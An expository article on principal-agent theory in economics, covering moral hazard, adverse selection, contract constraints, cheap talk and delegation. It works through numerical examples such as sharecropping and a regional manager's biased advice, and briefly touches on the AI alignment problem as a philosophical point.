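# Conflicting incentives and hidden information in principal-agent problems

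## What is a principal-agent problem?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from hers and who knows or does something she cannot see. For example, shareholders rely on managers, clients on lawyers, and insurers on the drivers they cover. The principal's main protection is a contract, an enforceable rule set in advance that bases payments or decisions on what both sides can observe and a court can verify. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such rules, treats conflicting interests and hidden information as harmful mainly when they occur together.

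Farm tenancy is one of the oldest cases. In *Book III* of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described sharecroppers, or metayers, who farmed with seed, cattle and tools supplied by the landlord and split the harvest equally with him. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, quote a complaint Smith passed on from France that tenants used the landlord's cattle "rather in carriage than in cultivation". A tenant kept everything he earned by hauling goods with the cattle, but owed the landlord half of any extra crop he grew by ploughing with them. The landlord could measure the harvest but could not easily monitor how the tenant used the cattle during the year.

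Smith thought tenants who shared the crop had a plain interest in a large harvest, and he did not conclude that sharing made them work too little. He worried more that they would never invest their own savings in the land when the landlord took half of the return. Laffont and Martimort point out that modern theory is more critical of the equal split, and some hypothetical figures show why.

Suppose a good harvest is worth 100 and a poor one 20. A careful tenant gets a good harvest three years in four, and a careless one gets it one year in four. Care costs the tenant 24, counting both the extra work and the hauling he gives up. It raises the average harvest from 40 to 80, so landlord and tenant together gain 16. Under an equal split, however, the tenant receives only 20 of the extra 40 and bears the whole cost, so he is careless and each party averages 20. Care is worth its cost to him only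 once his share reaches 60 per cent (24 divided by 40). At that share the landlord averages 32 and the tenant 48, or 24 after his costs, so both do better than under the equal split. More generally, in Laffont and Martimort's sharecropping model, the smallest share that induces effort equals the cost of effort divided by the average extra output it yields. A contract like this, which pays a fixed share of output, is a linear contract.

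### The common model

Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, sets out the general version in compact form. The agent chooses an action a, which costs him c(a). The action and chance together produce output y, which belongs to the principal, and the contract specifies a payment w(y) for each level of output. Writing E[· | a] for the average when the agent takes action a, the two payoffs are:

Agent: E[w(y) | a] − c(a)

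Principal: E[y − w(y) | a]

An agent who rejects the contract gets his outside option, ū, the value of his best alternative. These payoffs apply when both parties care only about averages. If the agent dislikes risk, we replace w(y) with a utility u(w(y)) that rises more and more slowly as the payment grows.

The principal is assumed to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This looks like a strong assumption, although Smith thought that masters generally held the bargaining power over their workmen. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, defends it as a modelling convenience. If the agent could hold out for more, the modeller can raise ū to the level the agent would win and solve the same problem. A shift in bargaining power may also leave the efficient action unchanged. In an example where the principal can see effort and an extra dollar matters equally to the agent however rich he is,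 Rasmusen finds an efficient effort of about 6.59 whichever party makes the offer, and only the division of the gains changes. With a utility function under which money matters less to a richer agent, effort falls from 0.77 to 0.63 when the agent makes the offer, because he takes part of his gain as leisure.

The model also assumes a court that enforces the contract. Laffont and Martimort warn that this assumption is stronger than it looks. Nobody breaks the contract in equilibrium, so the court never has to punish anyone, but the parties comply because of the threat of punishment, and judges need some reason to carry it out. Laffont and Martimort resort to the judges' concern for their reputation. They concede that this argument is awkward, since a principal and an agent with reputations to protect might reach an efficient outcome on their own.

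The agent may hide what he does after signing the contract or what he knew before signing it. A hidden action is something he does, such as the tenant's use of the cattle. A hidden type is a fact about the agent or his circumstances, written θ. In the basic model of Laffont and Martimort, the agent is a producer and θ is his cost per unit. The principal knows how likely each cost is, but not which one this agent has. She therefore offers a set of contracts, called a menu, each with a quantity q to deliver and a payment t, and the contract he chooses reveals his type.

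| Stage | Hidden action | Hidden type |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | Both parties know the same things | The agent learns his type θ; the principal knows only the odds |
| Offer | The principal proposes a payment rule w(y) | The principal proposes a menu of pairs (q, t) |
| Reply | The agent accepts or refuses | The agent picks a pair or refuses |
| Performance | The agent chooses a, unseen; then chance intervenes and output y appears | The agent delivers the q he picked |
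| Settlement | The principal pays w(y) | The principal pays t |

What the agent knows when he signs affects the terms he can insist on. A tenant farmer signs before he knows how the harvest will turn out, so the contract has to be worthwhile for him only on average, and a bad year may leave him worse off than if he had refused. A producer who already knows his cost will refuse a menu of contracts unless at least one is worthwhile for him at that cost.

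### Constraints and benchmarks

The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting as by refusing:

E[w(y) | a] − c(a) ≥ ū

Laffont and Martimort find an early statement of it in Smith's remark that a man "must always live by his work". The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer the action meant for him to every alternative a′:

E[w(y) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[w(y) | a′] − c(a′)

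For hidden types, let q(θ) and t(θ) be the quantity and payment meant for type θ. Both constraints then have to hold for every type, and the incentive constraint stops each type from gaining by posing as another type θ′:

Participation: t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ ū

Incentive: t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ t(θ′) − θq(θ′)

Because of the incentive constraint, the principal has to solve the agent's optimisation problem as part of her own. She wants the contract that is best for her, but she cannot tell what a contract is worth until she has worked out what the agent will do under it. She must also choose a payment for each possible output, while the agent chooses only an action. Rasmusen recommends a procedure that Grossman and Hart developed in 1983. For each action, the principal finds all the contracts that would lead the agent to choose it and keeps the cheapest. She then compares the actions under those contracts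 and picks the one that leaves her the most after paying the agent.

In the tenancy example, suppose the tenant's outside option is 20 and the landlord can offer only shares of the crop. The smallest share that secures care is 60 per cent, which gives the tenant 48 out of an average harvest of 80 and leaves her 32. If she settles for carelessness, she must still offer half, since the tenant would refuse anything less, and she keeps 20 out of 40. She therefore does better by securing care. At exactly 60 per cent, the tenant is indifferent between care and carelessness. Carroll resolves such ties by including a recommended action in the contract, which the agent follows when no other action suits him better. The tenant nets 24, and the 4 above his outside option is his economic rent.

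To judge how well a contract performs, economists compare it with what the parties could achieve if nothing were hidden. The surplus is the value created for the principal minus the agent's cost:

S(a) = E[y | a] − c(a)

The payment cancels out of the surplus because one party receives what the other pays. In the hidden-type model, the surplus is V(q) − θq, where V(q) is the value of quantity q to the principal.

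The first-best is the best outcome attainable if the principal could observe and contract on everything. She would have the agent take the action a* with the largest surplus and pay him just enough to accept:

First-best payoff of the principal: S(a*) − ū

The second-best is the best outcome attainable given what she cannot observe:

Second-best payoff of the principal: the largest E[y − w(y) | a] over all a and w that satisfy both constraints

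In the farm example, the tenant is careful in the first-best. The surplus is 80 − 24 = 56, of which the landlord would keep 36. Her best share contract gives her only 32, but the second-best allows any payment rule. If she pays the tenant 8 after a poor harvest and 56 after a good one, the tenant is willing to be careful and nets exactly 20, which leaves her the full 36. So the second-best may coincide with the first-best. It can fall short when the tenant dislikes risk, or when limited liability, a floor on payments that is usually zero, rules out the penalties that a contract would need.

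### What a court cannot check

Sometimes both parties know a fact but cannot base a contract on it because no third party can check it. Such information is usually called non-verifiable. In Rasmusen's example, a client and a barber may both know that a haircut was especially good, but no court could enforce a promise to pay $50 for a good haircut and $10 for any other.

The harm this does depends on what else the court can observe. In Rasmusen's extreme case, the wage can depend on neither effort nor output. The agent then accepts any non-negative wage and makes no effort, so the principal, foreseeing this, offers zero.

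Laffont and Martimort reach a much more hopeful result for a supplier whose cost both parties learn after they sign the contract. The court can observe deliveries and payments but not the cost, so each party reports the cost to the court. If the reports agree, the court enforces the efficient quantity for that cost and a payment that just covers it. If they disagree, there is no trade and no payment. A principal who expects the agent to tell the truth would lose her gain from trade by lying. An agent who expects the principal to tell the truth makes zero profit whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie.

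The scheme is flawed because, when the true cost is low, both parties reporting a high cost is also an equilibrium. The agent prefers that outcome because he is paid for a cost he does not bear. Laffont and Martimort remove this false equilibrium by replacing "no trade" with specially chosen quantities and payments for each kind of disagreement. They conclude that non-verifiability alone need not make the parties worse off, provided that the court is competent and honest. That is a strong condition, and a court willing to run such a scheme is probably harder to find than one that will enforce a simple price.

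### Where the names come from

Economists usually call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden type "adverse selection". Both terms come from insurance. Insurers used "moral hazard" for insured people's ability to change the odds of the event they had insured against, and tended to regard it as an ethical failing. According to Laffont and Martimort, Kenneth Arrow kept some of that connotation when he introduced the idea into economics in 1963, and sought remedies in changing people's ethical attitudes. Mark Pauly objected in 1968 that people who ask for more medical care when it is free are simply responding to its price.

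"Adverse selection" is now a less fitting name. It originally described a real problem for insurers. As Carroll explains, an expensive health policy that covers most costs is especially likely to attract very sick people, whom the insurer least wants as customers. Economists then extended the term to almost any model in which the agent knows his own type. In Carroll's main example, a seller offers several quality levels to buyers with different tastes. A given quality costs her the same to provide whoever buys it, so there is nothing adverse about who selects what. Laffont and Martimort similarly object that adverse selection is a possible consequence of hidden knowledge and a poor name for the knowledge itself, but they keep the term because everyone uses it.

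Usage varies in borderline cases. If a worker discovers his own ability only after signing the contract, Rasmusen calls this "moral hazard with hidden knowledge", but acknowledges that others would call it adverse selection.

Laffont and Martimort trace the main steps in the development of the modern theory, from about 1963 to 1979. George Akerlof's 1970 paper followed Arrow's of 1963 and was one of several that showed how badly hidden information can upset a market. The problem was so serious that many theorists set aside their models of the whole economy and went back to studying two traders. In 1973, Stephen Ross explicitly recast moral hazard as a problem between one principal and one agent. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling started a line of work in finance that focused less on idle managers than on managers who choose projects for their private benefits, including perquisites.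 In 1979, Bengt Holmström helped give the hidden-action model its present form and proved that the agent's pay should depend on any signal that carries information about his effort.

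## Why does the trouble need both conflicting interests and hidden information?

The interests of the principal and agent may agree or conflict, and they may have the same information or either may know something the other doesn't. The principal must design incentives only when their interests conflict and information is hidden.

| | Nothing is hidden | Something is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | The agent does what the principal would have done | The two must coordinate, but the agent needs no inducement |
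| Conflicting interests | The principal writes the action into the contract | The principal must give the agent a reason to act well or to tell the truth |

Suppose the landlord in the tenancy example could see how the tenant used the cattle and prove it in court. The tenant would still rather haul than plough, but she could offer him 44 a year for careful farming and nothing for careless farming. If he farmed carefully, he would keep 20 after his costs of 24, which is as much as he could get elsewhere and more than the nothing he would get for careless farming. The landlord would keep her first-best payoff of 36. The wage is the same in good years and bad, so the contract suits even a tenant who dislikes risk, and it never requires him to pay a fine.

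Laffont and Martimort derive the general result that when a court can verify effort, a risk-neutral principal, who cares only about averages, pays a fixed wage that just covers the agent's cost and bears all the risk herself. A principal who knew a producer's cost could likewise order the efficient quantity and pay him exactly what it cost. Carroll remarks that perfectly informed parties would have essentially no incentive problems to solve, but this is true only if the court is as well informed as they are.

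If the parties share the same interests but hold different information, economists call them a team. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of teams in a 1972 book. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory covers who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules the members should follow.

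For example, suppose one member learns a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The other must choose an action as close to that number as possible, and both lose the square of the distance. If the first member can state the number, they lose nothing. If the first member can send only one of two signals, they should agree that one means "below a half" and the other "above a half". The second member then chooses 1/4 or 3/4, and the average loss is 1/48. A third signal would cut it to 1/108. A bonus for accuracy would not reduce this loss, because both members already want the same thing.

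Some team problems are very hard to solve, but the difficulty does not concern motivation. As Groves put it in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), the standard team problem involves no incentive problem because it involves no conflict of interest. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012), a paper on control theory, recounts that Radner found a general solution for teams with quadratic costs whose members all act on given information. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that the problem becomes much harder when one member's decision affects what another member observes. The first member then has a reason to encode information in the decision, and the best strategy becomes complex. Scattered information also restricts the use of standard tools such as dynamic programming, according to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023). The paper therefore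 recasts the team's problem as that of a single coordinator who acts on the information all the members share.

Laffont and Martimort therefore call conflicting objectives and decentralised information "the two basic ingredients of incentive theory". They also quote Kenneth Arrow's 1968 explanation of why the two so often occur together. The principal selects an agent for his specialised knowledge, and for that reason she "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

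### Is conflict necessary at all?

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that principal-agent problems are fundamentally problems of asymmetric information, which conflicting values may make worse. Conflicting values are not sufficient, he argues, because a fully informed principal can control the agent by contract, an argument he takes from Laffont and Martimort. Nor are they necessary, since two parties who want the same thing may still fail to achieve it. In his example, the principal chooses a number and both parties get paid only if the agent guesses it.

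The claim about sufficiency is sound within the model, though LaCroix acknowledges that the model is an idealisation and may not describe real dealings well. His claim that complete information gives the principal complete bargaining power is less convincing, because in the standard model her bargaining power comes from the assumption that she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, regardless of what she knows.

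The guessing game is weaker evidence than it seems. Only the principal has private information, and she would gladly share it with the agent if she could. The agent does nothing in secret. He already prefers the action she prefers, so the incentive constraint does not reduce her payoff, and Marschak and Radner would have called this a team problem.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as a principal-agent problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explicitly adopts a broad definition. He holds that the alignment problem for AI can arise whenever the agent's objective differs from the principal's or one of them knows something the other does not, so neither condition is necessary by itself. He is right if the term "principal-agent problem" covers every case in which delegation turns out worse than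 it would have with full information, since that can happen even when interests are shared. If the term covers only the losses that arise because the agent must be willing to do what the principal wants, then both conflicting interests and hidden information are necessary.

The same paper repeats that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for problems in economic settings, but says that these problems arise from the way incentives and information interact. This is close to Laffont and Martimort's view. LaCroix makes an exception for AI systems. He thinks misaligned objectives can create a problem in these systems because people program the objectives and cannot specify them completely.

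The narrower definition is probably more useful in economics because the remedies differ. A telephone call would solve the guessing game, but it wouldn't help a landlord whose tenant has an incentive to lie about the cattle.

### Selling the firm

Conflict and hidden information can also occur together and do no harm. Suppose the agent's action is hidden, but he is risk-neutral and rich enough to bear any loss that may arise. The principal can sell him the entire output for a fixed price p:

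w(y) = y − p, where p = S(a*) − ū

If he takes action a, his payoff is

E[y | a] − p − c(a) = S(a) − p

The agent pays the same price whatever he does, so he chooses a*, the action with the largest surplus. That leaves him S(a*) − p = ū, just enough for him to accept. The principal receives S(a*) − ū, her first-best payoff. No contract could give her more, because the two payoffs always add up to S(a), which cannot exceed S(a*), and the agent must receive at least ū. Carroll's proof requires no assumption about how many actions the agent has or how they affect the odds.

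On the farm, the sale amounts to a fixed rent of 36. The tenant keeps 64 after a good harvest and loses 16 after a poor one. He averages 44, or 20 after costs, if he is careful, and only 4 if he is careless. The landlord does not need to watch the cattle or even measure the crop.

A sale gives the tenant a stronger incentive than he needs. Care raises the chance of a good harvest by one half and costs 24, so a gap of 48 between the two payments is enough. The payments of 56 and 8 from the earlier example provide exactly that gap. With these payments the tenant never owes anything, but only because his outside option of 20 obliges the landlord to pay him well. If his outside option were zero, the payments would fall to 36 and −12, and he would need savings of 12 to get through a bad year. Laffont and Martimort give the general formula for that case. Let π₁ be the chance of a good result with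 effort, π₀ the chance without it, and c the cost of effort:

Payment after a good result: (1 − π₀)c / (π₁ − π₀)

Payment after a poor result: −π₀c / (π₁ − π₀)

The penalty grows as effort makes less difference to the odds. Carroll considers the outright sale unrealistic for a similar reason, since an agent in charge of a large project might have to absorb enormous losses.

### Signing before the type is known

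A similar sale works for hidden types if the agent signs early enough. Take a producer who does not yet know his cost per unit, θ, but will learn it before he produces. The principal agrees to pay him the full value of whatever he delivers, less a fixed price T:

t(q) = V(q) − T

Once he knows his cost, he chooses q to maximise V(q) − θq − T. This is the surplus minus a constant, so he delivers the efficient quantity q*(θ) at every cost. The principal sets the price equal to the average surplus less his outside option:

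T = E[V(q*(θ)) − θq*(θ)] − ū

The producer then expects to receive ū and is willing to sign. The principal gets T and cannot do better, for the same reason as before.

Suppose V(q) = 10q − q²/2, the cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the outside option is zero. Another unit is worth 10 − q to the principal, so the efficient quantity is 8 at the low cost and 6 at the high cost. The surplus is then 32 at the low cost and 18 at the high cost, and the price is the average of the two, 25. A producer who turns out to have the low cost gains 7, and one with the high cost loses 7. Neither would do better by imitating the other, since the low-cost producer would gain only 5 by delivering 6 units and the high-cost producer would lose 9 by delivering 8.

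The principal could reduce the gap between the two producers' payoffs from 14 to 12, but no further. A low-cost producer can always deliver the 6 units meant for the high-cost one and save 2 on each, so he must end up at least 12 better off. The producer must therefore bear some risk if his choice is to reveal his cost. Laffont and Martimort point out that a risk-averse principal will be happy with this arrangement, because she receives the same amount whatever the cost.

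There is an exception when the efficient quantity rises with the producer's cost, for instance because costlier units are also worth more to the principal. No menu can then induce the producer to choose the efficient quantities, even if he is risk-neutral and signs before he knows his cost.

### What prevents the sale

Both versions of the sale work because the agent bears the uncertainty, so they fail when something limits the losses he can or is willing to bear.

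When the agent's action is hidden, the loss comes from his risk aversion or limited liability. A risk-averse agent demands extra pay for an uncertain income, so the principal prefers to partly insure him and accept weaker effort. An agent with limited liability cannot pay the penalty after a poor result, so the principal has to motivate him with larger rewards and leave him a rent.

When the agent's type is hidden, his private knowledge at signing is enough to cause the trouble, even if he is risk-neutral and rich. A producer who already knows that his cost is 4 will not pay 25 for a business that is worth 18 to him. If the principal cuts the price to 18 to keep him, a low-cost producer gains 14. She can do somewhat better with a carefully designed menu of contracts, but she cannot recover the full 25.

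Early signing also requires a court that will enforce the contract even when it turns out badly for the producer. If he can walk away once he learns his cost, the contract must be worthwhile for him whatever that cost turns out to be, just as if he had known it from the start. Laffont and Martimort find that extreme risk aversion has the same effect. As the agent's risk aversion grows without limit, the best early contract approaches the best one for an agent who already knows his type when he signs. An infinitely risk-averse agent considers only the worst case, so the principal has to make that case acceptable to him.

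### When no money can change hands

In many relationships the principal cannot sell anything to the agent because payments are impossible or inappropriate. A legislature does not charge its committees for the right to decide, and a treasury does not usually sell budgets to ministries. The principal can still listen to the agent or let him choose, and a simple model shows how much she loses in each case.

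The agent learns a state θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal would like the action x to equal θ, and the agent would like it to equal θ + b, where b is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance from his or her own ideal:

Principal's loss: (x − θ)²

Agent's loss: (x − θ − b)²

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses the example of a regional manager who knows local conditions and wants more capacity than headquarters does. Suppose his bias b, the extra capacity he wants, is 0.1. If headquarters could charge him 0.2 for each unit of capacity, he would choose exactly θ, the amount headquarters wants, and his bias would do no harm, but without payments some loss is inevitable.

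A principal who ignores the agent does best to choose 1/2. Her expected loss is

∫₀¹ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

#### Cheap talk

Suppose instead that the agent can send any message without penalty, the principal cannot check it, and she then chooses whatever action she prefers. Economists call this cheap talk. If she believed every report, an agent who observed 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the action he wanted. If she corrected for this by subtracting 0.1, he would exaggerate more, so his reports cannot reveal exactly what he observed.

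Vague messages can be credible even when the agent's interests conflict with the principal's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the agent divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true state. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, confirming the theorem.

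With two messages, let t be the state that separates "low" from "high". The principal responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. An agent who observes exactly t must be indifferent between these actions, so his ideal, t + b, lies halfway between them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3

"Low" therefore covers states from 0 to 0.3, and "high" covers the rest. The principal chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The high interval has to be wider because the agent is tempted to exaggerate. If his state is slightly below 0.3, the vague "high" message would produce an action that is too large for him, so he prefers to say "low".

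Within an interval of length ℓ, the principal's mean squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her expected loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.37/12 ≈ 0.0308

Three messages are impossible at this bias. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4b, or 0.4. Even if the first interval had no length at all, the others would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, Jain and Roy show that j messages require a bias below 1/(2j(j − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three. They also give the expected loss with j messages:

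1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3

For two messages, this is 1/48 + b². A team restricted to two messages would also lose the 1/48. The b², here 0.01, is the further loss from dividing the states unevenly. But a team would not restrict itself to two messages when it can add more without penalty, so conflict ultimately causes the whole 0.0308 loss.

The agent is worse off too. The principal's action is correct on average, so the agent's expected loss equals hers plus b², or about 0.0408. If he could commit to telling the truth, she would choose θ and he would lose only 0.01. But she wouldn't believe such a promise, because he would want to break it as soon as he knew the state.

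Other equilibria exist at every bias, including one in which the principal ignores all messages. The figure of 0.0308 assumes that the principal and the agent settle on the most informative equilibrium. This is reasonable, since both prefer it before the agent learns the state, but the model does not require it.

#### Delegation

The principal may do better to let the agent decide, because the decision then reflects everything he knows, even though it also reflects his bias. If she gives him complete freedom, he chooses θ + b and she loses b² = 0.01 in every state, about a third of her loss under cheap talk.

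Bengt Holmström, in his dissertation of 1977, studied a principal who commits in advance to the set of actions that the agent may take. In this example her best choice is to cap the action at 0.9. For states up to 0.8, the agent can still have his ideal, and she loses 0.01. For higher states he chooses 0.9, which is closer to what she wants. Her expected loss is

0.8 × 0.01 + ∫ (0.9 − θ)² dθ over states from 0.8 to 1 ≈ 0.0080 + 0.0007 = 0.0087

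The best cap equals the average of the states in which it binds. With a cap at k, those states run from k − b to 1, so k = (k − b + 1)/2, which gives k = 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3 for any bias b up to 1/2.

Jain and Roy prove that no other set of permitted actions would do better. Suppose a restriction moves the agent's choice away from his ideal by e, so that x = θ + b + e. The principal's loss becomes

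(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

She can gain only where the restriction pushes him below his ideal, making e negative. If she bans a range of actions in the middle, an agent whose ideal falls in the lower half of the banned range moves down, and one whose ideal falls in the upper half moves up. The 2be terms cancel on average, but the e² terms remain and make her worse off.

A cap can lower some agents' actions without raising others'. However, a cap at k improves on a loss of b² only in states θ within b of k. Its total benefit is therefore at most the integral of b² − (k − θ)² over a band of width 2b, which is 4b³/3. A cap at 1 − b achieves this maximum.

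Delegation works only if the principal can commit to accepting the agent's choice. When the agent chooses 0.5, she can infer that the state is 0.4 and would like to overrule him. If he expected her to do so, his choice would be only a message, as in cheap talk.

The case for a simple cap also depends on the model's assumptions. *Random Cap* (2026) studies a principal who draws the cap at random to guarantee herself a certain payoff in the worst case, and its results rely on quadratic losses and a constant bias. If the agent's bias varies with the state, the principal may need to draw a floor at random as well as a cap.

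#### How the loss grows

Jain and Roy also consider a neutral mediator who hears the agent privately and recommends an action, which the principal is free to reject. With the best mediator her loss is b(1 − b)/3 for any bias up to 1/2. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.0300, hardly better than direct conversation. Their formulas give the following expected losses for the principal:

| Bias b | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
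|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Best cheap talk | 0.0033 | 0.0159 | 0.0308 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Best mediator | 0.0033 | 0.0158 | 0.0300 | 0.0533 | 0.0700 | 0.0833 |
| Full delegation | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0293 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |

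If there were no conflict, any arrangement that used the agent's knowledge would reduce the principal's loss to zero. With even a small bias of 0.01, the principal loses about thirty times as much under cheap talk as under delegation, because the agent has to be vague about every state to be believed about any. Once the bias reaches 1/4, he can no longer tell her anything useful. Full delegation becomes worse than ignoring him at a bias of about 0.29, but delegation with a cap on his choices still helps her until the bias reaches 1/2.

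The way the loss grows also determines whether the principal benefits from knowing how large the conflict is. In Jain and Roy's example, the manager's bias depends on future demand, and headquarters can commission a public forecast before he gives his advice. The forecast cannot change the average bias. Suppose the bias will be either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. Without a forecast, both sides act as if it were 0.1. With a mediator, the forecast lowers the expected loss from 0.0300 to 0.0267, because the loss grows less than proportionately with the bias. With a cap, the forecast raises the expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0147, so headquarters would be better off without it unless it needed to know about demand for its own planning.

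## What does the principal lose when she cannot see the agent's action?

A principal who cannot see the agent's action usually gets less effort than she would like and pays more for it. Her loss comes from the agent's limited liability, his dislike of risk, or both.

### An agent who cannot pay a fine

Suppose the tenant in the farm example has no savings and an outside option of zero. He cannot pay the fine of 12 that he would owe after a poor harvest, so the landlord has to raise both payments by 12, from 36 to 48 after a good harvest and from −12 to zero after a poor one. The tenant nets 12 after his costs, and the landlord keeps 44 instead of 56. When there are two possible results and the outside option is zero, the agent's rent equals the fine he cannot pay.

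With more than two results, the principal also has to decide which to reward. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three actions and three results, where the results are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The agent cares only about averages, his outside option is worth zero, and no payment can be negative.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost | Average value | Surplus |
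|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Full effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the principal could see the action, she would pay the agent 2 for full effort and keep the whole surplus of 4. When she cannot see it, her best contract pays him 3 for the top result and nothing for the others. Full effort then earns him 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, and some effort earns him 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. He is indifferent between the two and, by the usual convention, chooses full effort because she prefers it. She pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5, which leaves the agent a rent of 0.5. An entry fee of 0.5 would recover the rent, but he would then owe her money whenever the result was worth only 1.

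To see why she pays nothing for the middle result, let t₁ and t₇ be the payments for results worth 1 and 7. Full effort makes the top result more likely by 1/3 and the middle one less likely by 1/3. It costs the agent 1 more than some effort, so he is willing to make it only if

(t₇ − t₁)/3 ≥ 1, or t₇ ≥ t₁ + 3

If the principal pays anything for the middle result, she must therefore raise the payment for the top result by the same amount. If she adds a payment of 1 for the middle result but leaves the payment for the top result at 3, the agent switches to some effort, and her payoff falls from 3.5 to 2.

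The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under the action the principal wants divided by its probability under the action she fears. Here the ratio is 5/3 for the top result and 1/3 for the middle one. Suppose a promise is worth 1 on average to an agent who makes full effort. To an agent who makes only some effort, the promise is worth 0.6 if it depends on the top result and 3 if it depends on the middle one. Paying for the result with the highest ratio therefore gives the agent the most to lose by slacking for each unit of expected pay.

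Carroll proves that the principal can always pay only for the highest output under two main conditions. Each step up in effort must make higher outputs relatively more likely, and effort must have diminishing returns. He also warns against this contract if the principal may be wrong about what the agent can do. If the agent finds a method that takes slightly less effort and yields the top output just as often but otherwise yields nothing, he will use it, because the contract pays him nothing for the middle outputs. In the example the principal would lose only 1/6, but the loss could be severe where the middle outputs are valuable.

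#### When she settles for less effort

The rent gives the principal a reason to accept less effort than is efficient. In the example, she can obtain some effort by paying 2 for the top result. This pays the agent 1 on average, which just covers his cost, so he has no rent. Full effort would raise the surplus by 1, but half of that gain would go to the agent.

If the top result is worth 5 instead of 7, full effort is still efficient, with a surplus of 2.33 against 2 for some effort. But the principal keeps only 4.33 − 2.5 = 1.83 from full effort, compared with 3 − 1 = 2 from some effort. She therefore settles for some effort, and the two parties together lose a third of a unit. She settles for less than the efficient effort whenever the top result is worth between 4 and 5.5. Carroll shows that under the same conditions as before, the principal never asks for more than the efficient effort,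 though she may if those conditions don't hold.

#### Which actions a contract can induce

There are some actions that no contract can induce. The simplest case is an action that gives the same odds of every result as another action but costs the agent more, since the agent will always prefer the less costly one. *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991) shows more generally that the principal can induce an action unless some mixture of the agent's other actions gives the same odds of every result at a lower average cost.

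Suppose the agent in the example has a fourth action that costs 1.2 and yields results worth 0, 1 and 7 with probabilities 1/2, 1/12 and 5/12. He could get the same probabilities by tossing a coin between no effort and full effort, at an average cost of 1. Under any contract, the coin toss is worth 0.2 more to him than the fourth action, so at least one of no effort and full effort must be better for him than the fourth action.

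The condition never excludes the most efficient action. If a mixture of other actions gave the same results with less effort, at least one of them would have a larger surplus than the most efficient action, which is impossible. So the principal can always motivate a risk-neutral agent to act efficiently, but she may find the rent too high.

### An agent who dislikes risk

Now suppose the agent can pay fines but dislikes risk. The principal, who is still risk-neutral, would insure him completely if she could see his action. Since she cannot, she has to expose him to some risk, and she wants to do it as cheaply as possible.

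Let f(y | a) be the probability density of output y when the agent takes action a. Let f_a be the rate at which that density changes as he works a little harder. For a given action, the principal looks for the pay rule with the lowest average cost that satisfies both constraints:

Participation: ∫ u(w(y)) f(y | a) dy − c(a) = ū

Incentive: ∫ u(w(y)) f_a(y | a) dy = c′(a)

The second line means that a little more effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay by exactly as much as it raises his cost of effort. Let λ be the amount the principal would save if the agent's outside option fell by one unit of utility, and μ the amount she would save if the marginal cost of effort, c′(a), fell by one unit.

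Suppose she raises the pay for one particular output y by a tiny amount. Per dollar, this costs her f, the likelihood that she will have to pay it. It also makes the job more attractive, which is worth λu′(w)f to her, and changes the incentive to work, which is worth μu′(w)f_a. Under the best contract the cost equals the benefit:

f = λu′(w)f + μu′(w)f_a

Dividing by u′(w)f gives the condition that Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, made central to the theory:

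1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ · f_a(y | a)/f(y | a)

The left side is what it costs the principal to give the agent one more unit of utility, and it rises with his pay. If effort were visible, μ would be zero and the agent would receive the same wage at every output. Holmström proves that μ is positive when effort is hidden. The agent then earns more than that wage at outputs that extra effort makes more likely, and less at outputs that it makes less likely. His pay differs most from that wage where f_a is large relative to f. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis 2022) describes these outputs as informative but rare, so the principal seldom has to make the large payments.

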